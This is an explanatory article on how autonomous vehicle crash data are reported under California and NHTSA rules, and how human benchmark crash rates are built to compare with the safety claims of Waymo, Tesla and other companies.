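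A computer can apply the thresholds to a car's logs, so companies have little room to argue about what counts. They could still lower the number by changing how the car drives. From 35 miles per hour, a car that brakes at 4.9 meters per second squared, just under the threshold, needs about 25 meters to stop. At 8 meters per second squared, it needs about 15. A company might tune its cars to brake more gently in borderline cases, though limiting emergency braking for the sake of a statistic would be reckless. The count also includes only braking by the automated driving system, so a cautious safety driver who brakes first improves the company's score, even though the same caution could have worsened it under the old rule.

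Companies also report each test car's autonomous miles every month, with separate totals for tests with and without a safety driver. Mileage leaves little room for interpretation, and it lets outsiders turn the other counts into rates. It also supplies some of the mileage missing from the federal crash database. But companies do not have to break down their miles by speed limit. The braking count covers only faster roads while the mileage covers all of them, so a company that tests mostly on 25-mile-per-hour streets will seem to brake hard very rarely.

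Companies now send the DMV the same crash report they file with NHTSA, whether the car was testing or deployed. If the federal government withdraws its Standing General Order, companies testing in California must keep reporting under the June 2025 version. The DMV can also ask for sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. A company would find it harder to leave out a crash than a takeover, because a crash often involves another driver or a police report. The common form should make comparisons easier, though they would still have to allow for how serious the crashes were and where the cars had been driving.

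Police notices are the only part of the new system that starts with someone outside the company. Since July 1, 2026, officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a car in autonomous mode apparently break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or 24 hours if the officer marks the incident as dangerous.

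The California State Assembly points out that the notices carry no set penalty, and it worries that the California DMV might never learn of a notice if the company doesn't forward it. The DMV partly addressed this in the final text by requiring officers to send it a copy of any notice they issue outside a traffic stop. After a traffic stop, though, the officer can leave the notice in the car with the registration papers, and the DMV has to rely on the company to forward it. The number of notices will also depend on how many officers are around and how willing they are to write them. A company with cars in downtown San Francisco could easily collect more notices per mile than one in a quiet suburb, even if its cars drive better.

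## How crashes are reported, and which companies' records can be checked

NHTSA designed the crash report that companies now also send to California. The agency had been learning about crashes involving automated driving late and unevenly, so in 2021 it issued the Standing General Order, which made reporting compulsory. The reports are still the only national record of such crashes, and anyone can download them. But they don't include how far the cars drove, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate only for companies that publish their mileage.

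### What the Standing General Order requires

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to the manufacturers and operators named in an attached list, which includes carmakers such as Ford, suppliers such as Bosch and developers of driving systems such as Nuro. Private owners and dealers do not have to report. The order covers Level 2 systems as well as automated driving systems, though companies can leave out more of the minor Level 2 crashes.

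A crash on a public road can be reportable if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before the impact or during it. Without such a window, a system that gave up two seconds before hitting a wall would have a clean record. The car does not need to have touched anything. If it brakes for no reason and two cars behind it collide, that can count too. The deadline depends on how serious the crash was:

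- A company has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to a hospital, an airbag went off in any vehicle, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other "vulnerable road user". For cars with an automated driving system, a crash after which any vehicle needed towing also falls under this deadline.
- A company has until the 15th of the following month to report a less serious crash, and only if the car had an automated driving system. The damage must be likely to exceed $1,000, unless the company's car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object, in which case any damage is enough.

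The time allowed for reporting a crash starts when the company hears of it from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and the company may not wait to verify the facts. A company that files a late, incomplete or untruthful report can be fined up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The form asks for the car's make and model, the type of road, what the car was doing before the crash, what it hit, which airbags went off and the worst injury alleged. It also asks for a written narrative. Companies can ask NHTSA to treat three answers as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. An outsider would want these answers most, because they link a crash to a software version and explain how it happened. According to NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing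 General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency withholds the information until its chief counsel rules on the request, even if the request is later denied.

### What changed in June 2025

The current version of the order took effect on June 16, 2025. Under the previous version, companies had one day to report deaths, hospital visits and crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that this forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly serious crash.

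The new $1,000 threshold matters more for anyone studying crash rates. Companies previously had to report every crash of an automated driving system that did any damage. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives an example of a crash that no longer has to be reported, in which another vehicle hits the automated car, does less than $1,000 of damage, and injures nobody. A company's monthly count could therefore have fallen in the summer of 2025 with no change in its driving. The automated car will also have hit something in a larger share of the crashes still reported, because those no longer reported were mostly ones in which someone else hit it.

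The amendment also stopped requiring companies to file a monthly report when they had nothing to report. This saves paperwork, but an outsider who finds no reports from a company can no longer tell whether it had no crashes or failed to file.

### What it takes to clean the data

NHTSA does not even require companies to disclose how many vehicles they run, and its crash counts depend on how well each company can detect crashes. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data automatically will learn of more Level 2 crashes than one that waits for customers to call, so its record will look worse.

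Researchers have to do a lot of work before they can use the counts. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full study behind the IIHS summary, began with every report on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024.

| Stage of the cleaning | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports in the federal database | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicates and updates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation engaged and a usable narrative | 736 |
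| Crashes that a person would have reported to the police, or might have | 159 |
| Waymo crashes among these with no human driver in the car | 64 |

The duplicates arose partly because two companies could be responsible for the same car. General Motors and Cruise, for example, each filed a report for every Cruise crash. The 2025 amendment mostly ended this double reporting. The researchers then removed about a quarter of the 977 incidents. A person had been driving in 107 of them, 88 happened off public roads, and 76 were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. Some incidents fell into more than one group.

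To make the last cut, from 736 crashes to 159, the three researchers read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both. For Waymo's driverless cars the split was 25 and 39, so excluding the "maybe" cases would have cut the company's total by more than half. IIHS found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers even with those cases included, which makes the finding more cautious. The researchers' judgments also fit the police involvement recorded in the reports. The police had been involved in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

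This method depends on the narratives, and nearly all of them had something blacked out. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to forbid companies from redacting whole narratives and to replace vague phrases such as "minor damage" with standard categories. They also call their approach unsustainable, because three people cannot keep reading every report as fleets grow.

The researchers also had records of 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and ten for Zoox, but they could not turn these into rates. Police-reportable crashes made up 35% of Cruise's crashes and 18% of Waymo's. This may be because Cruise had worse crashes or because Waymo reported more trivial ones.

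### What Waymo and Zoox let outsiders check

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage for each of five areas, from 92.1 million miles in Phoenix to 8.6 million in Atlanta. It also publishes a file listing each crash's federal report number and the categories Waymo assigned to it. Researchers can use these numbers to find the same reports in NHTSA's database, recount the airbag crashes and dispute any that seem miscategorized.

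Waymo's published crash rate leaves out two kinds of crash that the company reports to NHTSA. One is a crash in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if someone alleges that the car contributed to it. The other is a crash in which the Waymo car was legally parked. Police databases do not count such vehicles either, so leaving them out makes the comparison with human drivers fairer. But if a Waymo brakes badly and causes a crash behind it without being hit, that crash will not affect the published rate. A skeptic could find these cases in NHTSA's data and add them back.

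Outsiders still cannot check some of Waymo's evidence, such as the video its staff sometimes use to establish that an airbag went off in a third vehicle. The company considers it "highly unlikely" that any injury or airbag crash is missing. That is easy to believe for airbags but less certain for injuries, because someone whose neck starts to hurt the next day may never tell Waymo, and the order does not require companies to look for such details.

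Nobody outside Waymo audits the mileage on its website, but a small error would hardly matter. If Waymo overstated its miles by 10%, its crash rates would look about 9% lower than they are. It would have to overstate its miles more than fivefold to account for its whole advantage in airbag crashes. That would be hard to sustain in California, where companies also report mileage to the state.

Zoox files the same crash reports but does not publish comparable mileage. Researchers could calculate a crash rate for its California testing, using its test crashes there and the about 1.2 million test miles in its 2025 disengagement report. That rate could not be applied to its passenger service elsewhere.

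### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla has two records that people often confuse. One covers Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the Level 2 system in customers' own cars. The other covers its robotaxis. In a safety report on its website, Tesla reported in November 2025 that cars using FSD traveled about 5.1 million miles between major collisions, compared with 699,000 for the average American driver, which would make FSD about seven times safer. Tesla executives have claimed that it is ten times safer.

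This comparison counts different crashes for FSD and for the national average. Tesla counts a major collision when an airbag or a similar restraint goes off in its car. For the national average, it uses a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Many cars are towed after crashes that didn't set off an airbag, so the national average includes crashes that would be left out of FSD's count. A Reuters investigation found that this mismatch inflated Tesla's claim threefold, according to the electric-car news site Electrek. Dividing by three would reduce the sevenfold advantage to a little over twofold.

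Tesla says it chose the towing data because the alternatives fit less well. One federal database consists mostly of crashes with only property damage, and another covers only fatal crashes. But federal data also include a closer match, a separate category for crashes in which airbags went off, as Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal point out in a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

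The cars and their drivers differ too. The self-driving safety specialist Koopman notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that cars in the national figures average more than 12 years old and often lack newer safety features. A new car from another company would also do better than that average. Driver age probably helps Tesla as well, because teenagers crash far more often than middle-aged people and few teenagers own a recent Tesla. The method Tesla describes does not adjust for either difference.

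Road type also matters, because highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, but it is harder to adjust for. Tesla now gives separate figures for highways and other roads, which is an improvement. But the federal sources it uses do not split the national average this way, so Tesla split it using the ratio it found among its own manually driven cars. It estimated the national rate of minor collisions in a similar way, which means that part of the "U.S. average" comes from private Tesla data.

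FSD's figures can also change with the mix of roads. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that miles off the highway rose from 36% to 42% of FSD driving in about a year. Motorhead treats the shorter distance between collisions over that period as a deterioration, but some of that drop in distance would have happened with the same software because people were using it on harder roads.

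Timing is also disputed. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active in the last five seconds before impact, while the federal window is 30 seconds. At 60 miles per hour, a car covers 440 feet in five seconds and half a mile in 30. Tesla, quoted in the news story *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, argues that its window already captures cases in which the driver takes over or the system disengages shortly before impact. That seems reasonable for most crashes, and a 30-second window will include some that had nothing to do with FSD. Still, Tesla could publish figures for both windows so readers can see how much they differ.

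Tesla's best reply is to compare FSD with manually driven Teslas, which it calls "the most direct and statistically valid" test because the cars and the data collection are the same on both sides. Tesla's *Article 39*, a summary of its FSD data, puts the rate of major collisions with FSD 40% to 69% below that of manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The comparison removes the problems with car age and crash definitions, and much of the difference between drivers. The advantage it shows, between 1.7 and 3.2 times, is also much smaller than the headline figure.

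Even this comparison has a weakness, because drivers decide when to use FSD. If they switch it off in a snowstorm or a confusing construction zone, the hardest miles count as manual driving. An outsider would need trip-level data to correct for this, and Tesla has not published any. The corrected comparison would still describe FSD with a driver supervising it.

The federal reports do not supply the missing information. The senators write that Tesla has regularly redacted the details of crashes involving FSD. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found three more deadly crashes in which Tesla had reported one of its driver-assistance systems as engaged, but the redactions limit what the public can learn about them. NHTSA also told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it was opening an audit because Tesla had submitted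 many reports several months after the crashes.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor aboard. Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) gave the first widely quoted count. Fortune (2026) used that count and an estimate of about 800,000 paid miles to calculate a rough rate of one crash every 57,000 miles. The calculation left out miles driven without a paying passenger, which makes the rate look worse. It also included bumps that a human driver would never report, so the rate cannot be compared with police statistics.

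For most of that first year, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA knew what had happened in the crashes, because Tesla redacted every narrative. No other operator of automated driving systems did so. In May 2026 Tesla released all 17 narratives it had filed by then. Electrek concluded that most of the crashes were not the system's fault, though a few were worrying. EVwire, another electric-car site, calculated that the average speed was 5.9 miles per hour, and several of the Teslas were standing still when something hit them.

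The narratives also showed when a car was being driven remotely, which the other fields did not record reliably. Motorhead found five Tesla crashes in which a remote operator had been driving, usually because the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five, and in two it did not mark a remote operator on the form. Motorhead found no similar case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. People can debate whether such a crash should count against the software only because the narratives are available.

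Tesla began removing the safety monitors in January 2026. In July it told investors that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Motorhead counted three reportable crashes involving the driverless cars in May and three in June. Both statements can be true, since "notable" has no fixed meaning and the order covers crashes with minor damage. Even if everyone agreed on what "notable" meant, the claim would not show much, because average human drivers would have fewer than one airbag crash in 380,000 miles at Waymo's benchmark rate for Austin.

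According to Motorhead, the driverless fleet had driven nearly two million miles and been in 24 crashes by the end of September, or about one crash every 80,000 miles. One of the crashes sent someone to a hospital. Nine of the 24 happened in August and six in September, but the fleet was growing quickly, so the increase may only reflect more driving.

Tesla has since added the Cybercab, a vehicle it built for the service. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reported eight Cybercab crashes in two months. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish report on the same crashes, four happened in driverless service at about five miles per hour or less, and the two with reported injuries happened during faster trials with a test driver.

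### Who holds the evidence

Each company has the best data on its own crashes and the most to gain from a good result. Its cars record the crash, its staff write the narrative, and its lawyers decide what to ask NHTSA to withhold. It can also stop publishing its mileage if the numbers get worse. Regulators can depend heavily on the company's account, and in 2023 Cruise left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

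Waymo's record deserves more trust than Tesla's, mainly because outsiders can check it for mistakes in more ways. But Waymo publishes by choice, so its rates probably make the industry as a whole look safer than it is. Still, the absence of a rate for Zoox is not evidence that its cars are dangerous.

Former employees are another source, but they have a different bias. Seven people who had labeled driving video for Tesla told Reuters they would not trust FSD to drive them, according to Carrier Management (2026). One said, "We have all seen it fail." They had seen far more of FSD's mistakes than an ordinary owner would. But part of Tesla's review work concerned near misses, and people whose job is to review failures cannot easily judge how rare those failures are.

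Several proposals would give outsiders more information. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and location, with separate totals for driverless and supervised operation. The senators would also require companies to disclose the data and methods behind any public safety claim. NHTSA's 2026 request to continue crash reporting does not add a mileage requirement. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA rule that would identify ways to measure the safety of automated driving, but the first step is only to ask for public comment. Virginia's transportation department has warned that more states may set up their own reporting if the federal requirements shrink.

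If mileage reports were compulsory, companies would still supply the figures themselves. But an inspector could check them against odometers and charging records, and a company that filed a false report would risk the same daily fines as for a false crash report.

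## How a human crash rate is built for comparison

Even with audited mileage, a company's crash rate means little without a human rate to compare it with, and the human rate is harder to measure. A Waymo logs every mile and detects almost every contact, but human drivers keep no such log and don't report many of their minor crashes. Researchers have to estimate how often people crash from records that police forces and highway agencies keep for other purposes.

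Waymo's own staff developed most of the current method. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) set out the basic approach. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) added a correction for where in a city the fleet drives, and *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) divided the result into eleven crash types. The crash and mileage data are public, so outsiders can redo the calculations, which is worth doing because several of the choices in the method change the result by a third or more.

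### Choosing a crash that both sides record

Crash reports from driverless fleets include very minor contacts. In 41% of the crashes Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Police records of human crashes have a much higher threshold, which varies by state. Scanlon and colleagues give thresholds of $1,000 of damage in California and $300 in Arizona, while Pennsylvania requires a report only if a vehicle needs towing. Comparing "all crashes" on both sides would therefore count minor contacts for driverless fleets that police records omit for human drivers.

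Scanlon and colleagues recommend choosing outcomes that are hard to miss and that mean the same thing in both sets of records, such as an airbag going off, a serious injury or a death. They advise against using towing as an outcome, because a human-driven car usually needs a tow when it no longer runs, whereas a driverless car may need one because a light knock damaged a sensor. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types in federal reports with that in human crashes, also lists towing among its data pitfalls.

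Waymo's comparison covers airbag crashes, serious injuries and injuries of any severity. It classifies each injury crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, including people outside the Waymo. Counting only its own occupants would make the company look better, since its cars often travel empty.

### From county records to a rate

The next step is to collect police-reported crashes from state databases and total miles driven in the same places from highway agencies, which estimate the miles from traffic counts. Scanlon and colleagues used 2022 data for three counties where Waymo operated (Maricopa, which contains Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles). Local data are important because human crash rates vary widely from place to place. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that on surface streets, drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers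 in Boston. A national average would be about three times too low for Memphis and three times too high for Boston.

Researchers then have to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Scanlon and colleagues imagine a town with six cars that each drive 2,000 miles in a year. Two of them collide with each other, and another runs off the road. That makes two crashes in 12,000 miles, or one every 6,000 miles. But three cars crashed, so on average a driver in the town crashes once every 4,000 miles. A robotaxi company's crash rate is comparable to this second figure, because the company counts each time one of its own cars crashes and divides by its own cars' miles, leaving out the miles driven by any other car in the crash.

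The United States had 5.93 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.53 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing an autonomous fleet's crash rate with the lower number would make the fleet look 78% worse than it should.

The rate also depends on whether it counts people or vehicles. In 2021, crashes killed 1.37 people per 100 million miles driven in the United States, while 1.96 vehicles were involved in fatal crashes over the same distance. Waymo also points out that a rate of injured people per mile would fall as its fleet grew, even if its cars crashed just as often. More crashes would involve two Waymos, and the rate would include both cars' miles but count each injured person only once.

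Scanlon and colleagues next removed trucks, buses and motorcycles, which raised the national rate by 4%, and then freeways, which raised it by another 19%. In San Francisco, leaving out freeways raised the rate by 33%. Waymo's service did not use freeways at the time, so including them would have understated the human crash rate on the streets Waymo used.

This step is rough because the crash files and the mileage files classify roads differently. For California, the researchers dropped all crashes and miles on state highways, including some slow stretches that are really city streets. For Maricopa County, they identified surface-street crashes by speed limit and by road-name endings such as "Ave" or "Blvd". Waymo's newer freeway service needs its own benchmark, which Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues have since built in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*.

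### Crashes that never reach the police

NHTSA researchers estimate that about 32% of crashes with a nonfatal injury are not reported to the police. Dividing the number of police-reported crashes by 0.68 therefore estimates the full number, which raises the crash rate by a factor of 1.47. Waymo applies this adjustment to its benchmark for injuries of any severity.

The benchmark for all of Waymo's areas together is 3.77 crashed vehicles per million miles with the adjustment for underreporting and about 2.56 without it. Waymo's rate is 0.67, which is 82% below the adjusted benchmark and about 74% below the unadjusted one. Scanlon and colleagues suggest publishing both versions as bounds, which seems right because the 32% underreporting estimate is quite uncertain. It is a national figure that combines insurance records, police data and a telephone survey, and Waymo says that underreporting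 may differ between cities.

The adjustment also assumes that Waymo learns of nearly every injury in its crashes. Waymo probably learns of more injuries than the police do, because people hurt in a crash with a large company have a reason to report their injuries to the company, and Waymo counts any alleged injury. But it can still miss some, so the full adjustment may slightly overcorrect in Waymo's favor.

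Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so its benchmarks for these are more likely to be too low than too high. A San Francisco project compared hospital records with police reports and found no police report for 39% of vehicle occupants, 33% of cyclists and 28% of pedestrians with severe injuries. The project's definition of "severe" included any visit to a trauma center, so it does not exactly match the police category, but gaps this large suggest that the city's true rate of serious crashes is well above the official one.

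For minor crashes, the corrections for underreporting are too uncertain to be very useful. NHTSA's figures imply that 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported. Researchers at Virginia Tech, using cars fitted with cameras and sensors, put the share at 84% for crashes with more than $1,500 in damage. The first estimate gives a national benchmark of 8.9 crashed vehicles per million miles for any damage or injury on surface streets, and the second gives 19.8. A fleet with 12 crashed vehicles per million miles would have a rate a third higher than human drivers under the first estimate and 40% lower under the second.

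### Where the fleet drives

Waymo's cars spend more of their time in busy commercial districts than ordinary drivers do, so even a county average can be the wrong comparison. Chen and colleagues divided each county into cells of about 1.3 square kilometers and calculated a human crash rate for each one. They then averaged the cells, giving each a weight proportional to Waymo's mileage there:

benchmark = Σ mₛλₛ / Σ mₛ

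where mₛ is Waymo's mileage in cell *s* and λₛ is the human crash rate in the same cell. The result estimates how often human drivers would crash if they spread their miles across the city as Waymo does.

Suppose people in a city drive as many miles downtown as in the suburbs, and crash eight times per million miles downtown and twice per million in the suburbs. Their average is five crashes per million miles. For a fleet that drives 80% of its miles downtown, weighting the two rates by the fleet's mileage would give a benchmark of 6.8.

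The reweighting raised the benchmark for police-reported crashes by 38% in San Francisco, 21% in Los Angeles and 14% in Phoenix. It raised the benchmark for serious injuries by 47% in San Francisco but made no clear difference in Los Angeles.

The correction does not always help Waymo. Most of the company's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were in the Sunset, a neighborhood with relatively few crashes. Reweighting lowered the benchmark, so a comparison with the plain county average would have made Waymo look better. For Waymo's early fleet in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, the reweighted benchmark was almost identical to the county average.

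A cell of 1.3 square kilometers can still contain both a dangerous avenue and a dozen quiet side streets. The researchers avoided smaller cells because police reports often give imprecise locations and the public traffic data leave out many local roads. They think coarse cells probably pull the benchmark toward the county average and so make the correction too small. Missing local traffic could also distort it in either direction, because a cell whose side streets are missing from the mileage data will seem more dangerous than it is.

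### Why San Francisco's benchmark is so much higher than Phoenix's

Waymo's current injury benchmark is 6.71 for San Francisco and 1.95 for Phoenix. The table shows the 2022 data for the two counties at each step, in events per million miles. The crash rates and the final row are calculated from the published counts and multipliers.

| Step | San Francisco | Maricopa (Phoenix) |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 2.59 | 2.00 |
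| Crashed vehicles instead of crashes | 4.24 | 3.91 |
| Passenger vehicles only | 4.39 | 3.93 |
| Surface streets only | 5.86 | 4.31 |
| Only crashes with a reported injury | 3.98 | 1.24 |
| With the underreporting adjustment | 5.82 | 1.81 |
| Reweighted by where Waymo drove | about 8.0 | about 2.2 |

Up to the fourth row, San Francisco's rate is at most 36% higher than Maricopa's. The gap becomes large when only crashes with injuries are counted. In San Francisco, 68% of the crashed vehicles in the police data were in a crash that injured someone, compared with 29% in Maricopa. The underreporting adjustment multiplies both rates by almost the same factor, and the reweighting widens the gap only a little.

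Part of the difference in these shares comes from how crashes are reported. California requires police to send the state their reports of injury crashes but not of crashes with only property damage, and some agencies send few or none of the latter. San Francisco's total is probably missing many property-damage crashes, which makes its injury share look higher. But those missing crashes cannot raise the number of injury crashes per mile, which is also three times Maricopa's.

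The most likely explanation is that more people are injured per mile driven in San Francisco, which is a single dense city, than in Maricopa, which includes many suburbs. Serious injuries show the same threefold gap. Current airbag benchmarks differ by much less, at 1.93 and 1.32, which is consistent with this explanation because a car can injure a pedestrian or cyclist without setting off an airbag. Some of the gap could still come from San Francisco police recording minor complaints of pain more often, and the published data cannot rule this out.

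Waymo's current benchmarks are somewhat lower than those in the last row of the table, perhaps because its cars now spread over a wider area. San Francisco still strongly affects the company's overall benchmark, which is an average weighted by Waymo's miles in each area. The Bay Area accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the injury crashes the benchmark predicts. If the Bay Area's benchmark equaled Austin's, 3.25, the overall benchmark would fall from 3.77 to 2.72 and Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 75%.

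### What annual mileage cannot show

Public traffic data give each road's average for a whole year, so they cannot show how many miles people drive at 2 a.m. For San Francisco, Chen and colleagues used an estimate of 2016 traffic by time of day. Waymo did 40% of its driving between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24% for human drivers, and people crashed more often in those hours. Adjusting for time of day alone raised the benchmark by 5% for injury crashes and 16% for airbag crashes. It lowered the benchmark for fatal crashes by 2%, but that figure is based on very few crashes.

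A newer study, *Do time of day and day of week matter* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, used hourly traffic data from the company Inrix to solve much of the problem. It found that between midnight and 4 a.m. human crash rates are two to five times the overall average on weekdays and up to six times on weekends. Only 1.5% of human driving happens in those hours, so they barely raise the annual average. The share of Waymo's driving in those hours is about four times as large. Adjusting the human benchmark to match Waymo's miles by place, day and hour raised it to between 1.41 and 1.71 times the general human rate. Some of that increase comes from location, which Waymo's safety hub already adjusts for. The hub does not adjust for time, so it probably understates how often people would crash if they drove when Waymo does.

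Weather is harder to adjust for. Waymo stops its cars in very heavy rain and fog, while some people keep driving, and no public source records how many miles they cover in such conditions. Chen and colleagues say that these stops are fairly rare in Waymo's current cities. Neither the Waymo data nor the human data include much snow, so the benchmarks can't be used to judge winter driving in Boston.

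Police data also arrive months or years late, so researchers often compare recent robotaxi miles with older human ones. Los Angeles's rate of police-reported crashes fell by 9% between 2021 and 2022, while San Francisco's rose slightly. A 9% error matters little when a fleet crashes 80% less often than people, but it could change the conclusion about a fleet that crashes only 10% less often.

### Which human to compare with

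Adjusting for the time of day also raises a disagreement about what the benchmark is for. Late-night driving is dangerous largely because more drivers are drunk or tired. A city needs to include those drivers in the comparison if it wants to know how many crashes it would avoid by replacing the cars now on its streets at 2 a.m. with robotaxis. They are irrelevant to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver.

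Waymo's published figures use the average crash rate of everyone driving in the area as the human benchmark. Researchers have judged earlier safety technology, such as electronic stability control, against the status quo in the same way.

A benchmark for sober, attentive drivers would be more useful to a passenger, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. A researcher could remove the crashes in which police recorded alcohol, but the miles driven by drunk drivers would stay in the total. If impaired drivers account for 10% of miles and 30% of crashes, the true rate for everyone else is 78% of the average (0.7 divided by 0.9), but removing only the crashes would give 70%. The group of "attentive drivers" also changes constantly, because a driver can be attentive for an hour and then look at a phone for three seconds.

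Waymo has used simulation instead. *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) compared the responses of Waymo's software with those of a model human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the developing conflict, and reported that the software avoided more collisions. This is a demanding standard for emergency reactions, but it is not a crash rate, and it leaves out how often each driver would get into an emergency.

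Data on newer cars are easier to find. The reinsurance company Swiss Re led a study with Waymo that used insurance claims and included a separate benchmark for cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety features than the average car. Judging from the percentages Waymo quotes, these newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer bodily injury claims than the general population. The stricter benchmark therefore makes a modest difference. It also accounts, at least partly, for differences in who buys new cars, since those buyers may be more careful or older.

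Human ride-hail drivers might seem the closest match, because they work on the same streets at similar hours. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* describes a study of 5.6 million miles of ride-hail driving, which the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute carried out with General Motors and Virginia Tech. The study found a rate of 64.9 crashes per million miles, or one every 15,400 miles, which Cruise used as its main benchmark.

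The Michigan study's crash rate for ride-hail drivers is far higher than the other estimates. Scanlon and colleagues put San Francisco's rate for any damage or injury at 10.5 to 17.6 crashes per million miles, depending on the underreporting correction. The Michigan study combined insurance records with sensor data and set no clear minimum for a crash, so Scanlon and colleagues could not tell whether it had counted much lighter contacts or their corrections were too small. A fleet with 20 contacts per million miles would be 69% below the ride-hail rate but 14% to 90% above Scanlon's estimates for the city's drivers. A company that chose the ride-hail rate as its benchmark would therefore need to show that it counted crashes in the same way.

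*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) uses a different source for ride-hail crashes, the reports that companies such as Uber and Lyft file with the CPUC. These reports also have no minimum crash severity, and human drivers probably report a smaller share of their minor crashes than robotaxi companies do. Waymo says that no public data on ride-hail driving cover enough places and kinds of crash to support a full benchmark.

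Comparisons with the average driver still have by far the best data, but a company that claims more than an improvement on the status quo should report at least one stricter comparison, even an approximate one.

### The dispute over Cummings's comparison

In *Assessing readiness of self-driving vehicles* (2024), the engineering professor Mary Cummings compared the crash rates of autonomous vehicles with those of human drivers. According to Scanlon and colleagues, she built the human rate from national crash and mileage data that excluded interstates. For the autonomous vehicles, she used crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA, involving vehicles with and without safety drivers.

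They mainly object that Cummings counted crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for the autonomous fleets, an error they also found in several earlier papers. They also object that the human data included only police-reported crashes, while the companies' reports included crashes with any damage. By their national figures for surface streets, for every vehicle in a police-reported crash, between 2.2 and 4.8 vehicles are in a crash with any damage. The unit error inflates the fleet's relative crash rate by a further factor of about 1.8, so an analyst who made both mistakes would find that a fleet that drives exactly as well as people crashes roughly four to nine times as often.

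They also criticized Cummings for not adjusting for the cities where the fleets operated and for leaving out fatal crashes, which in effect counted those trips as crash-free. Including cars with safety drivers also makes the result harder to interpret as a measure of the software.

Cummings's comparison can be defended on several grounds. A crash-level rate is a legitimate measure of how many crashes a given amount of traffic produces, and in a 2021 review of six early studies, Young called the vehicle-level rate improper. Cummings also adjusted for road type, which most earlier studies had not done. National figures are simple and public, while each local correction gives the analyst another choice. The critics were all Waymo employees, and nearly every correction they proposed raised the human crash rate and so made Waymo look better. They accept that the missing fatal crashes may have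 only a small effect, and fatal crashes involved fewer than one in 200 of the vehicles in their national data.

Scanlon and colleagues are right that the human crash rate should count each vehicle in a crash. That means counting both cars in a rear-end collision, even if this seems to blame the driver who was hit, because Waymo's total also includes every crash in which someone else hits a Waymo. Both sides of the comparison have to follow the same rule, whoever was at fault. Scanlon and colleagues say Young's review gave no mathematical reason for the opposite view.

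On thresholds, Scanlon and colleagues are right that the human and driverless crash data do not match, but their corrections for minor crashes differ by a factor of two, so they cannot say what the correct human rate is. An analyst could reasonably refuse to multiply the human rate by such an uncertain number. It is better to leave out minor crashes and compare outcomes recorded for both groups, though in early 2024 the driverless fleets had too few serious crashes for this to show much.

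### The RAVE checklist

Disputes like this one led a group of researchers to write common rules. They met in Washington in January 2024 and published the rules as the *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025). RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. The 15 authors came from Waymo, Cruise, IIHS, Swiss Re, several universities and other organizations, and seven worked for companies developing autonomous vehicles.

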